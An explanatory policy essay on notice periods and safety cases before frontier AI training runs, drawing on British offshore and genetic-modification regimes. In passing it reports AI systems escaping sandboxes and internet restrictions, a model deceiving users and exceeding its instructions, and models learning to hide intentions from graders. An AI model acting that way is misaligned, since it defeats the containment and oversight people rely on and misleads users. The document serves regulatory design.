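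METR recommends that companies forecast what their next models will be able to do, avoid building models their safeguards can't handle, secure the weights, and test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely. Its recommendations don't include a waiting period before training, and a company could take all of these steps without filing anything with an authority. The case for a filing depends on the further claim that outsiders should be able to check whether the company has taken them.

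### What a developer could share in advance

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies committed to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training", where appropriate, and to share details they couldn't publish with trusted parties such as their home governments. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, builds on this commitment by listing eight kinds of information that the companies could share before a training run begins.

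| Information | What a government could do with it |
|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Reserve evaluators and prepare cyber defences |
| Expected computing power | See whether the run will cross a legal threshold |
| Description of the pre-training data | Judge, for example, whether biological sequences could give the model dangerous skills |
| Expected capabilities and nearness to risk thresholds | Prepare for new risks |
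| Plans for monitoring during training | Check that the company would notice a surprise |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Know who is responsible and assess threats to the site |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Help protect the weights from spies and thieves |
| Who will test the model, with what support and for how long | Compare the plan with what happens later |

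The government can use some of these items to check others. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If a company reports an enormous run but expects only a small gain in capability, the government has reason to ask why. Belfield acknowledges that such predictions can fail, so he also wants the monitoring plan. The check probably works best for pre-training, since a short period of reinforcement learning can change what a model does without much extra computing power.

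Belfield argues that the dates could also help evaluators plan their work and have staff ready when training finishes, which might speed up the evaluation. With advance notice, Apollo Research could have begun designing its missing experiments months before it received Claude Opus 4.6.

Belfield argues that companies already have all this information, so writing it down would take a small fraction of the time and money that a frontier run takes. They know when and where they will train, and their other commitments require them to predict capabilities and plan evaluations. This argument is persuasive for a short notice with dates and computing power, but a full safety case is much more work. The company has to connect its evidence into an argument and defend it against objections, and the people best able to do so are often safety researchers with other urgent work.

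To protect sensitive information, Belfield would have companies share different amounts with different audiences. A company could tell the public whether it considers its security sufficient, and tell the government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached. RAND, an American research organisation, intended the highest level to withstand leading state hackers. Release dates and costs are also commercially sensitive, so for each item he would weigh the harm to the company against the benefit of publication. He expects no competition-law problem if companies give such facts to the public or a government, though private exchanges between rivals could raise one.

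Hiding a large training cluster's location from the public achieves less than it seems to. Belfield writes that a cluster drawing a gigawatt of power is economical only for frontier training, and that satellite images can show its gas turbines or its connection to a power plant. The case for secrecy is stronger for detailed security plans. METR concedes that secrecy gives a model some protection, and a government office that collected every developer's plans would be an attractive target.

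### From notice to approval

An earlier paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), borrows its institutions from nuclear energy and proposes tightening the rules in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more capable, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, such as a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected capabilities, security and plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on it. Eventually, particular runs might need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments do. A run would not go ahead unless the regulator was assured that the risks were low enough.

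The staged path moves from notification to consent, with no step in which a company files its safety case, waits a fixed number of days and then starts training unless the regulator objects. Belfield doesn't explain why, but a waiting period would fit between the second and third stages. It would let the regulator learn how long a review takes before every run needed its approval.

A company could train a model without telling anyone. Belfield suggests that governments make access to advanced chips conditional on taking part, and that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymised reports of how companies use them. He cites a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

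The staged plan also depends on regulators having few runs to review. In 2024 Belfield expected that only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. Pre-training runs may still be that rare, but models are released more often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Some of these models may share a base model from a single pre-training run. A regulator could perhaps approve each new base model in advance, but it would need a much larger staff if every round of reinforcement learning also required approval.

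### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning

OpenAI has gone further than notice for its own runs. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026 call for safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, according to 卜's account in the Chinese press. The guidelines came shortly after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, an incident that led OpenAI to pause training on its most capable models. Applying safety cases to training fits the definition that Buhl and colleagues use, since they count training and fine-tuning as part of development.

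The technical part of the case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training here means keeping the training process from rewarding bad behaviour. Staff and AI agents search the training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit, and adjust the graders, the programs that score the model's attempts. The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of this awareness that would block the run. Automated graders should also not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model scored partly on its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions there.

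For containment, the company strengthens its sandboxes and the computers that host them, then keeps attacking them to find weaknesses. It stores records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter, so investigators can trust them after an incident. Monitoring has to catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

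OpenAI recommends that developers use checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack their own sandboxes. These checkpoints give better evidence than an older model could, but they don't exist until training has begun. A safety case written before the run therefore lacks this evidence, and the developer has to add to it as the model improves. OpenAI's wording about "continuing" a run fits these updates better than a requirement for a single filing before training would.

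After a colleague has written the dissent and the training team has replied, the case goes to the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom has a veto. The leader responsible for the run is also accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. An internal oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. OpenAI describes the committee as part of its foundation's board. No government agency has a role in the procedure.

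The Indian Express doesn't mention a minimum time for the review. The precise periods OpenAI has announced are for emergencies. In August it said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A senior leader could take a week or an afternoon to read a safety case. The veto lets leaders ask for more time, but they all work for a company that loses time to its competitors when a run is delayed.

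thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter commentary, judges that the guidelines would be a large improvement on current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out, without being sure that they would be enough. The company was still introducing them internally in September. By 18 November OpenAI wrote that it had brought in safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases. It had also decided to train frontier models with no live internet access and was setting teams of its strongest models to try to break out. These are the company's own statements, but they suggest that the work before a run involves rebuilding the research systems as well as writing about them. Help Net Security reported that some of this work had caused significant costs and delays.

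### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks shows how long such preparations can take when a company sets its own schedule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) presented the postponement as one of several voluntary steps towards the legislation he wants.

Anthropic used the delay to move technical staff to safety and security and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if the safety work was not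 satisfactory by January.

Six weeks is closer to an estimate of how much security work remained than to a lead time in the strict sense, because the period doesn't begin with a submission or end with an outside reviewer's decision. The estimate may be wrong. But if fixing the weaknesses takes six weeks or more and a reviewer discovers them in a 14-day review, the developer couldn't realistically fix them before the planned start and would have to postpone the run.

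According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are usually only a few months apart and Chinese models are seldom more than six to twelve months behind. A six-week delay could erase half of a company's three-month lead. A rule that delayed all American developers equally would keep them from losing ground to one another, but not to Chinese developers.

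Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see when the run begins. The blog adds that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Its writer believes that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders still have to rely on the company for the dates. The first item on Belfield's list would solve much of this problem. If Anthropic had given an authority its planned start date in the summer, the authority could have compared it with the actual date.

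The fixed waits in Amodei's essay, 60 to 90 days for all developers and 14 for Anthropic, apply after training. They are meant to stop AI systems from improving each other faster than people can follow. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Neither wait would require a company to delay its next pre-training run.

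Amodei also wants legislation to cover the period before training. He would require risk assessments, and would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. But neither he nor Belfield specifies how many days before training an assessment would be due. The closest precedent is the six-month period in the abandoned Commerce rule, which required only a notice.

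### The House of Commons committee

In November 2026 the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for powers over training but did not propose a notice period. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, recommends an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, a British organisation for technology lawyers, summarised the report's recommendations.

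The committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend services whose risks cannot be controlled. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. The committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

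The committee treats training differently from deployment. One of the ten weaknesses it identifies is the lack of mandatory, independently scrutinised safety assessments before high-risk systems are deployed. For training, testing and internal deployment, it criticises insufficient controls, and the regulator's specific power is to pause. A power to pause training doesn't in itself require a developer to file anything beforehand, but it would be much weaker without some advance notice, because a regulator can't pause a run it doesn't know about.

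The committee also singles out models whose release nobody can reverse. The same concern applies to some extent during training, because stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. A regulator worried about irreversible release would therefore also want to know, before a dangerous model exists, how the developer will protect it from theft.

A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This would catch some risks that arise between the developer's first filing and the system's release, provided the regulator learned of the change.

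The government doesn't have to follow the committee. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI development needed human control "at every level", transparency, oversight by independent experts and protection from malicious users, according to WSOC-TV. Checks before training would be compatible with these principles, but WSOC-TV reported no commitment to introduce such checks. Burnham's main stated goal was an international agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027.

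### What counts as the start of a run

Developers train a model through a chain of runs, many of which start from the result of an earlier one, so "before training" can refer to more than one moment. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users more than its predecessor had and went beyond its instructions. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the company still hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and make later GPT-6 models from it. A developer may therefore begin reinforcement learning several times after a single pre-training run.

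When a developer pauses training, resuming it could count as starting another run. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned run and, for two weeks, stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment. Help Net Security reports that the company had also stopped many other jobs and assessed them one at a time before letting them resume. A law requiring a safety case before "a training run" would have to specify which of these starts and restarts needed one.

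Consider an imagined model with the following dates.

- **1 June 2027:** pre-training begins, with 3 × 10^26 operations planned evenly over 90 days.
- **30 June:** the run passes 10^26 operations.
- **12 July:** a hardware fault stops the run, and engineers restart it the same day from a checkpoint.
- **29 August:** pre-training ends.
- **13 September:** a first run of reinforcement learning begins.
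- **25 September:** nobody answers a priority alert in time, so the run pauses. Staff find a harmless cause and restart it the next day.
- **10 October:** a test finds that the model has crossed a threshold for dangerous cyber capability.
- **1 December:** a second run of reinforcement learning begins from the same base model.

Suppose a law sets a lead time of 30 days. The date on which the developer must submit its documents depends on the trigger.

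| Trigger | Documents due | What the reviewer can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Planned computing above 10^26 operations | 2 May | Plans, forecasts, security and results from older models |
| Start of each new phase or run | 2 May, 14 August and 1 November | Plans first, then a checkpoint five-sixths through pre-training, then seven weeks of reinforcement learning |
| Capability reached midway | 10 October at the earliest, with training stopped until at least 9 November | A model that already has the capability |

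#### Planned computing power

A trigger based on planned computing power is the easiest to apply in advance. A company has to reserve the hardware, so it knows before training starts roughly how many operations it will use. Belfield defends computing power as a proxy because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone could already steal it.

The filing would cover everything that can be settled before a model exists, particularly security. The reviewer would learn little from it about how the model will behave in September. The threshold would also soon be outdated. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations and that a run of 2 × 10^29 might be possible by 2030, which is 2,000 times the level in the Commerce proposal. He expects regulators to raise the threshold so that it affects only a few systems. He also concedes that his plan would be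 much less compelling if better algorithms let companies build capable models with less computing.

A developer could avoid a threshold of 10^26 operations per run by describing pre-training of 3 × 10^26 operations as four runs of 7.5 × 10^25, each starting from the last checkpoint of the one before. To prevent this, the authority would have to add up the computing from every run in the chain. California's law counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total.

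But counting all training toward one total could require too many filings. Once pre-training has used 3 × 10^26 operations, a weekend of fine-tuning raises the total slightly, and a literal rule would require another filing. The law could exempt additions of less than, say, 10 percent, but this would miss some important changes, because small amounts of training can have large effects. CFG cites research in which people removed a model's safety guardrails through fine-tuning, which could cost as little as $200.

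#### A new phase

Tying submissions to training phases means the documents are due closer to when the evidence becomes available. By 14 August, the reviewer can examine a partly trained model and question the company about its planned reinforcement learning. OpenAI's guidelines are closest to this approach, since they apply to reinforcement learning runs.

The developer must file before pre-training ends or delay reinforcement learning. If it prefers to document the finished base model on 29 August, the 30 days end on 28 September and reinforcement learning starts 15 days late. Expensive hardware may stand idle during that time, although the company could use it for other work. An authority could reduce the delay by accepting the plans and security evidence on 14 August and a short update on 29 August.

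Training phases also have no fixed legal meaning. A company might mix reinforcement learning into pre-training, or call a new run a continuation. A better definition would probably refer to what the model can do in the training environment. Risk changes meaningfully when the model can first execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, whatever the company calls the phase. OpenAI made a similar distinction after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused work in its research clusters that involved such tools.

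#### A capability reached midway

A capability trigger responds to the danger most directly and spares models that turn out to be harmless. Companies already use versions of it, and METR finds that their safety policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI's late-2026 proposal for shared thresholds would base the first check on how well people can monitor a model, but it leaves open the exact threshold and how to pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

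When training crosses the threshold on 10 October, the dangerous model that the rule is meant to control already exists, and someone could steal it while the authority reads the safety case. If the developer needs two weeks to write the case, the earliest date training can restart moves from 9 to 23 November.

Tests can also detect a dangerous capability late. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective computing (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubled. If those methods stayed the same, the last two tests in the imagined pre-training run could fall on 15 July and 29 August, when the run reached 1.5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. A model that crossed a capability threshold on 16 July could train for another six weeks before anyone noticed. More frequent tests would shorten the gap but take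 more staff and computing time.

A developer could instead file once it forecasts that the model will cross the threshold. If it forecast in early September that this would happen around 10 October, the authority could spend the next month reviewing the safeguards while training continued. The developer would pause training only if the model reached the threshold before the review ended. This approach depends on good forecasts, and a company that wants to avoid a review has a reason to forecast low. An additional warning threshold, set well below the dangerous level, would give the authority something to measure.

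#### Restarts

None of these triggers works well if every restart counts as the start of a new run. The hardware fault on 12 July would delay the developer by a month, even though the model, data and safeguards had not changed, and the false alarm on 25 September would add another month. Managers would then have a strong reason to make the alerts less sensitive or discourage staff from pausing, to avoid such delays.

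If a training run stops for reasons unrelated to safety, a law could let the developer record the interruption and restart immediately from the same checkpoint under the same conditions. After a pause for safety, the developer could restart once it had documented the cause and shown that the original safety case still held. A full review would be necessary only if the investigation contradicted that case, for instance because the model had found a way out of its sandbox, or if the developer wanted to give the model new tools or weaken a safeguard.

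## British consent regimes for offshore installations and genetically modified organisms

British law on offshore installations and genetically modified organisms already separates changes that need a new review from changes that don't. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, oversees both fields. The operator of a new offshore oil platform has to submit a safety case six months before the platform starts work. Laboratories that modify organisms may start immediately or have to wait more than three months, depending on the risk. The most dangerous activities in both fields need consent, so these periods suggest roughly how long a regulator needs when work can't start without its approval.

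### From Piper Alpha to the safety case

In 1988 a leak on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, caused a fire and explosion that killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the owner or operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator for acceptance. Regulations followed in 1992. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recounts this history in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020), its review of the regulations of that name, and notes that operating an installation without an accepted safety case is an offence.

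At first, operators had to write a new safety case every three years. In 2005 the government replaced this with a single safety case for an installation's whole life, which the operator revises when something significant changes and reviews thoroughly every five years. The 2015 Regulations kept this arrangement and added requirements from an EU directive adopted after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico.

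HSE's review recommended keeping the regime. Its evidence is largely opinion, collected through surveys, workshops and interviews in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* (Burger, 2019). Most of the operators, safety representatives and inspectors who took part agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. But they all work within the system, and their approval doesn't show how many accidents it has prevented. Some also complained that safety cases kept growing and were becoming harder to use.

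### A platform from design to first oil

The operator of a hypothetical production platform wants to bring the first oil aboard on 1 October 2029. The 2015 Regulations give the decisions to a "competent authority", which for oil and gas is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly. In practice the operator deals with the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR), a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator.

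The operator first submits a design notification. It must do this early enough that the design and the later safety case can take account of anything the authority raises within three months. It must also send the notification before the field development plan, which supports its application to develop the oil field. An operator that wants to submit that plan on 1 September 2027 should send the notification by 1 June. The notification need only cover what the operator can reasonably address at that stage, and the authority must reply with comments or confirm that it has none.

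The authority comments on the design at this point but doesn't accept or reject it. The operator has good reason to act on the comments, because the same authority will later decide on the safety case. Before the safety case arrives, the authority can also demand any document it considers relevant, giving the operator at least 14 days to supply it. The operator must report material changes to the notified design as soon as practicable. Before it completes the design, it must also have a scheme in place for an independent verifier to check safety-critical equipment.

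The safety case is due by 1 April 2029. Under regulation 17, the operator must send it at least six months before starting operation, "or such shorter period as the competent authority may specify", and may not start until the authority has accepted it. The authority can shorten the period for a simple case. The regulation gives it no power to lengthen the period, but it can still delay operation by withholding acceptance.

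The Regulations also define the start of operation as either the installation's first drilling that may release petroleum or the first arrival of petroleum on board through a pipeline or well, whichever is earlier. Both are physical events that an inspector can check, which makes this trigger much easier to apply than the start of a training run.

The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out a 180-day timetable for a new production installation. The table applies this timetable to the imagined platform.

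| Day | Date in the example | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 April | The operator submits the safety case |
| 2–15 | 3–16 April | An inspector carries out an initial review and can return a case with little prospect of acceptance |
| 16–170 | 17 April–18 September | Specialists assess their parts of the case |
| 17–104 | 18 April–14 July | The operator answers the specialists' formal questions |
| 85–120 | 25 June–30 July | The assessment manager takes stock and considers whether to extend the timetable |
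| 171–175 | 19–23 September | The assessment manager prepares a recommendation |
| 176–180 | 24–28 September | A decision maker accepts or rejects the case |

The timetable uses almost the entire six months. If the decision comes on the last planned day, the operator has three days before its intended start. The specialists get up to 155 of the 180 days, and the rest goes to administration, the first check and the decision. The assessment manager tells each specialist what to examine, so they don't all need to read everything. According to the diagram, they also should not reassess information the regulator has already accepted.

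According to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025), a specialist raises an "assessment issue" when information is missing, inadequate or inaccurate and the measures against a major accident may therefore be insufficient. The operator has to answer each issue separately, and the inspector can send back an unsatisfactory answer. Specialists handle simpler points as routine clarifications.

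The timetable does not pause automatically. If an operator's answer is late or inadequate, the regulator can propose a later decision date, but needs the operator's agreement. Operators have little reason to refuse, since the alternative may be rejection. They also have little to gain from answering slowly, unlike developers under the American AI Security Act.

After the decision, the operator uploads a final copy with any amendments it promised during the assessment, so the regulator can accept a case before every correction is in the text. From then on, the operator must follow the procedures in the document. If the regulator later concludes that the proposed measures against major accidents are insufficient, it can prohibit operation.

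### Shorter periods for rigs, wells and changes

The six-month period applies only to new production installations. The table gives the other main periods in the 2015 Regulations, all of which the authority may shorten.

| Activity | Minimum lead time | Authority's role |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig | 3 months | Must accept the safety case |
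| Converting such an installation for production | 3 months | Must accept the revisions |
| Dismantling a fixed installation | 3 months | Must accept the revisions |
| Making a material change to an accepted safety case | 3 months, or 6 weeks if it concerns a combined operation | Must accept the revisions |
| Drilling a well, and most other well operations | 21 days | May object |
| Altering a well from a production installation, or inserting pipe, without drilling | 10 days | May object |
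| Running a combined operation between installations | 21 days | May object |

The last three rows are waiting periods. The period for well operations is short even though they can cause a disaster as bad as any on a platform, probably because other people have already done much of the checking. When an operator drills from a production platform, the authority has already accepted that platform's safety case. An independent well examiner has also reviewed the well, and the operator must consider the examiner's reports before declaring the design suitable.

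If the plan for a well changes materially after notification, the operator consults the examiner and sends the authority an update with the examiner's report. The authority can object to the change as it could to the original plan. The change doesn't restart the 21 days, which avoids delaying the project, but the authority may have to respond quickly if the update arrives shortly before drilling.

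Under the Regulations, moving a production installation to a new location or converting it to a non-production installation always counts as a material change to its safety case, while a well operation never does. The operator has to judge whether most other changes are material. The regulator then examines only the part of the safety case that has changed, according to HSE, and the revision doesn't reset the date of the next five-yearly review.

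A mobile rig has to be safe in more than one setting, so its owner's safety case must identify the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform. This task is harder for developers of general-purpose models, because users keep finding new uses for a model after its release, whereas a rig's owner knows the limited number of things it can do.

### Planned and actual assessment times

The 180-day timetable shows how long assessments are planned to take, and evidence on how long they actually take is patchy. Much of it dates from the 1990s, when HSE had to assess safety cases for installations already operating. *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1994) reports that HSE agreed with the industry to start with 61 priority cases, known as exemplars, and aimed to assess at least one from each North Sea operator as soon as possible. Operators could then use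 the feedback to improve their other submissions.

In an early progress report published in Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, HSE put the completion rate for internal milestones at 86 percent and rising. It conceded that its assessors had examined cases too thoroughly, sometimes duplicated each other's work, and raised too many points through formal notes, which produced a mass of paperwork and some confusion. HSE switched to discussing key issues informally and sending a formal note only if the discussion didn't resolve them.

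Figures in Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* allow a rough estimate of how long HSE took, on average, to assess a submission. HSE accepted 42 submissions in the six months to 31 May 1996, or seven a month, and had another 31 under assessment on that day. If submissions arrived at a steady rate and HSE accepted nearly all of them, the average assessment took about four and a half months (31 divided by seven). The figures combine new installations with abandonments, combined operations and revisions, so a new platform may well have taken longer.

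A more recent example suggests how much work the six months can involve. David Jamieson, whose consultancy helped an operator new to British waters, describes how the regulator assessed two safety cases for new installations at the same time (Jamieson (2020), in *AGCC Business Bulletin October 2020*). The regulator raised almost 100 issues that could have prevented acceptance. Jamieson was promoting his firm's services, but the number is plausible because OMAR has assessment templates for more than a dozen specialist topics, from structural integrity to human factors.

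Operators can complete some of HSE's templates themselves. HSE asks them to fill in at least the one for the initial review, which it says "significantly speeds up the assessment process". This is presumably because the inspector doesn't have to search a long document for each required item. An authority reviewing frontier models could save time in the same way, with little effort, by publishing the questions its reviewers will ask.

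By July 2018, 320 installations had moved to the 2015 Regulations, on a staggered schedule that spread the regulator's work over three years. Burger puts the one-off cost to the industry at about £43 million, or about £134,000 per installation. The regulator charged about £2.6 million for its assessments, or roughly £8,000 each. Most of the submissions were revisions to existing safety cases, so a first safety case for a new platform would presumably cost more.

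### Four classes of genetic modification

HSE's other regime covers "contained use", meaning work, mostly in laboratories, with genetically modified organisms (GMOs) behind physical, chemical or biological barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* divide work with micro-organisms into four classes. Each class needs stricter containment than the one below it, but classes 3 and 4 have the same notification and consent rules.

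Whoever is responsible for the work assesses its risks, decides which containment measures it needs and assigns the class accordingly. From class 2 upwards, they must first take advice on the assessment from a genetic modification safety committee. The table combines the Regulations with the descriptions of risk in HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?*

| Class | Risk | First work of this class at the premises | Later work at the same premises |
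|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | May start once HSE acknowledges the notification of the premises | No notification |
| 2 | Low | May start 45 days after the acknowledgement, unless the authority forbids it or agrees to an earlier start | May start on acknowledgement |
| 3 | Moderate | Needs consent, with a decision due within 90 days of the acknowledgement | Needs consent, with a decision due within 45 days |
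| 4 | High | Same as class 3 | Same as class 3 |

HSE has 10 working days to acknowledge a notification, which can lengthen each of these periods by as much as two weeks. Modified plants and animals fall outside the four classes. If the modification makes them more dangerous to people, the laboratory must notify HSE of the work and wait 45 days, as it would for its first class 2 project.

Waits are shorter at premises with earlier notifications or consents, because the authority already knows the building and the people and can concentrate on the new organism. In class 2, a laboratory can skip the 45-day wait if it has previously notified class 2 work there or already has consent for class 3 or 4 work. In classes 3 and 4, earlier notification at that level halves the decision time from 90 days to 45, provided the laboratory has complied with all relevant conditions of its existing consents.

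The 45-day and 90-day periods have different legal effects. In class 2, work may begin if the authority hasn't responded by the deadline. In classes 3 and 4, the authority has to decide by the deadline, so the laboratory knows when to expect an answer, but if the authority is late, the laboratory must still wait for written consent.

Suppose a laboratory plans its first class 3 project and submits a notification on 1 March 2027. If HSE acknowledges it on 15 March, the decision is due by 13 June. Anyone may send comments during the first 30 days, and the authority must take them into account. If HSE asks for more information on 14 May and receives all of it on 3 June, those three weeks don't count, and the deadline moves to 4 July. A second class 3 project notified and acknowledged on the same dates, at a site that qualified for the shorter period, would get its decision by 29 April if HSE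 didn't ask for more information.

This is a true clock stop, and a stronger rule also applies, which matters most in class 2. Once HSE requests additional information, the work may not begin until the authority approves it in writing, so a single request turns the waiting period into a consent requirement. If the work has already started, the laboratory must stop and, subject to any instructions from HSE, may only store or destroy the organisms until it has approval. The authority can therefore prevent a risky project from going ahead by default when it is worried but not yet ready to refuse.

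The Regulations are less strict about changes than the offshore rules are. If a laboratory changes the work in a way that may significantly affect the risks, or learns something new about them, it must immediately send the authority full details. It needs to submit another notification only if the change affects the class. The authority may also accept a single notification for a "connected programme of work", a series of activities that form one coherent programme, so a laboratory may not have to file for each experiment. The authority can suspend or stop any work at any time.

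The weak point is that the laboratory assigns the class itself. The authority checks the classification, but later class 2 work can start as soon as HSE acknowledges the notification, possibly before the authority has finished checking. A laboratory that wrongly put a moderate-risk organism in class 2 could be growing it within days.

### What might transfer to frontier models

AI governance researchers have mainly used these fields as precedents for requiring consent. Buhl and colleagues cite petrochemical installations, and Belfield cites high-risk biological experiments. These researchers haven't proposed the more detailed comparisons below, which are inferences from the two sets of British regulations.

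The design notification could suit the period before pre-training. A developer would send its plans for security, data, monitoring and testing while it could still change them easily, and the authority would have a fixed time to comment. As offshore, the developer would include only what it could reasonably know at that stage. It wouldn't need permission, but it would have to take account of the comments in a later safety case. Three months is probably too long for an industry that plans and releases models so quickly. The underlying rule, that notice must arrive early enough for comments to change the design, is easier to transfer.

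A later review would still need to cover far more for a model than for a platform. Engineers can judge much of a platform from its drawings, and the finished structure should behave roughly as they calculated. The operator can also submit the safety case during construction, so the six months need not delay oil production. An AI developer can describe its plans just as early, but nobody can tell from those plans whether the trained model will deceive its users. Much of the important evidence appears only near the end of development, when each extra week of review is likely to delay the release.

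An AI regulator could shorten that wait by following the GMO rules and approving the premises first, which for an AI developer would be the computing cluster. It could examine the cluster's security, sandboxes and monitoring once, then give training runs of the same risk class on that cluster a shorter review. A developer whose model had escaped from a sandbox, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face, would lose the shorter review until it had fixed the problem. This would give developers a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to maintain good containment.

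Approving the premises where a model is kept helps only while the model stays there. The 2014 Regulations don't apply to releasing or marketing modified organisms in cases that need a separate consent under environmental law. The periods they set are therefore a reasonable precedent for training and internal deployment, but a weak one for public release. They are an even weaker precedent for publishing a model's weights, because nobody can take the weights back afterwards.

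Lead times that depend on risk class would also avoid spending the same effort on every model. A small update could need only an acknowledgement, a model with moderate capabilities could face a 45-day waiting period, and one that might help someone build a biological weapon could need consent. Assigning the class in advance would be difficult, because a developer may discover halfway through training that its model belongs in a higher class, whereas a biologist usually starts with a known organism and a planned change. Developers would also be tempted to choose the lower class, so the authority should be able to check it before the work begins.

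Both regimes assume that whatever is under review changes little during the review. Offshore, a material change takes three months, and OMAR doesn't allow an operator to submit concurrent safety cases for one installation. If an AI authority applied the same rules to a model, the developer could make about four material changes a year. A model that changed every week would go through roughly 13 versions during a 90-day assessment, so the authority would approve a version that was no longer in use.

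The rules for wells and connected programmes suit such a product better. An authority could accept a safety case for a base model, its computing cluster and a defined programme of further training, with limits on the model's tools and capabilities. Minor versions within those limits would need only an immediate notice. A new reinforcement learning run could have a waiting period of around 21 days, and the developer would have to file an independent evaluator's report with the notice, much as a well requires a report from its examiner. Only changes beyond the limits would require a full review. The developer would have to show that the limits contained the risk, which is much harder for a model than for a well because a modest amount of training can change how a model behaves.

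Urgent safety fixes need separate treatment. An offshore operator whose activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident must act to reduce that risk, if necessary by suspending the activity, and notify the authority within 24 hours. The operator also has a defence in court for departing from its safety case if following the case would have been against the interests of health and safety and there was no time to revise it. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that found a serious jailbreak could add a filter the same day and report the change the next day, without waiting for a review designed for more dangerous changes.

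## Review clocks for drugs, chemicals and mergers in the United States

US reviews of clinical trials of new drugs, the manufacture of new chemicals, and company mergers have longer public records than the British regimes. In each field, a federal agency initially has a fixed 30 or 90 days to examine a submission, but the laws differ on what happens if the agency hasn't finished by then.

| | First clinical trial | New chemical | Merger |
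|---|---|---|---|
| Initial period | 30 days | 90 days | 30 days for most deals |
| Default outcome | The trial may begin | Manufacture may not begin | The companies may merge |
| How the agency gets more time | It imposes a clinical hold | It extends the period by up to 90 days, or agrees a suspension with the company | It asks for more information |
| Can the wait end early? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

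### Thirty days before a first clinical trial

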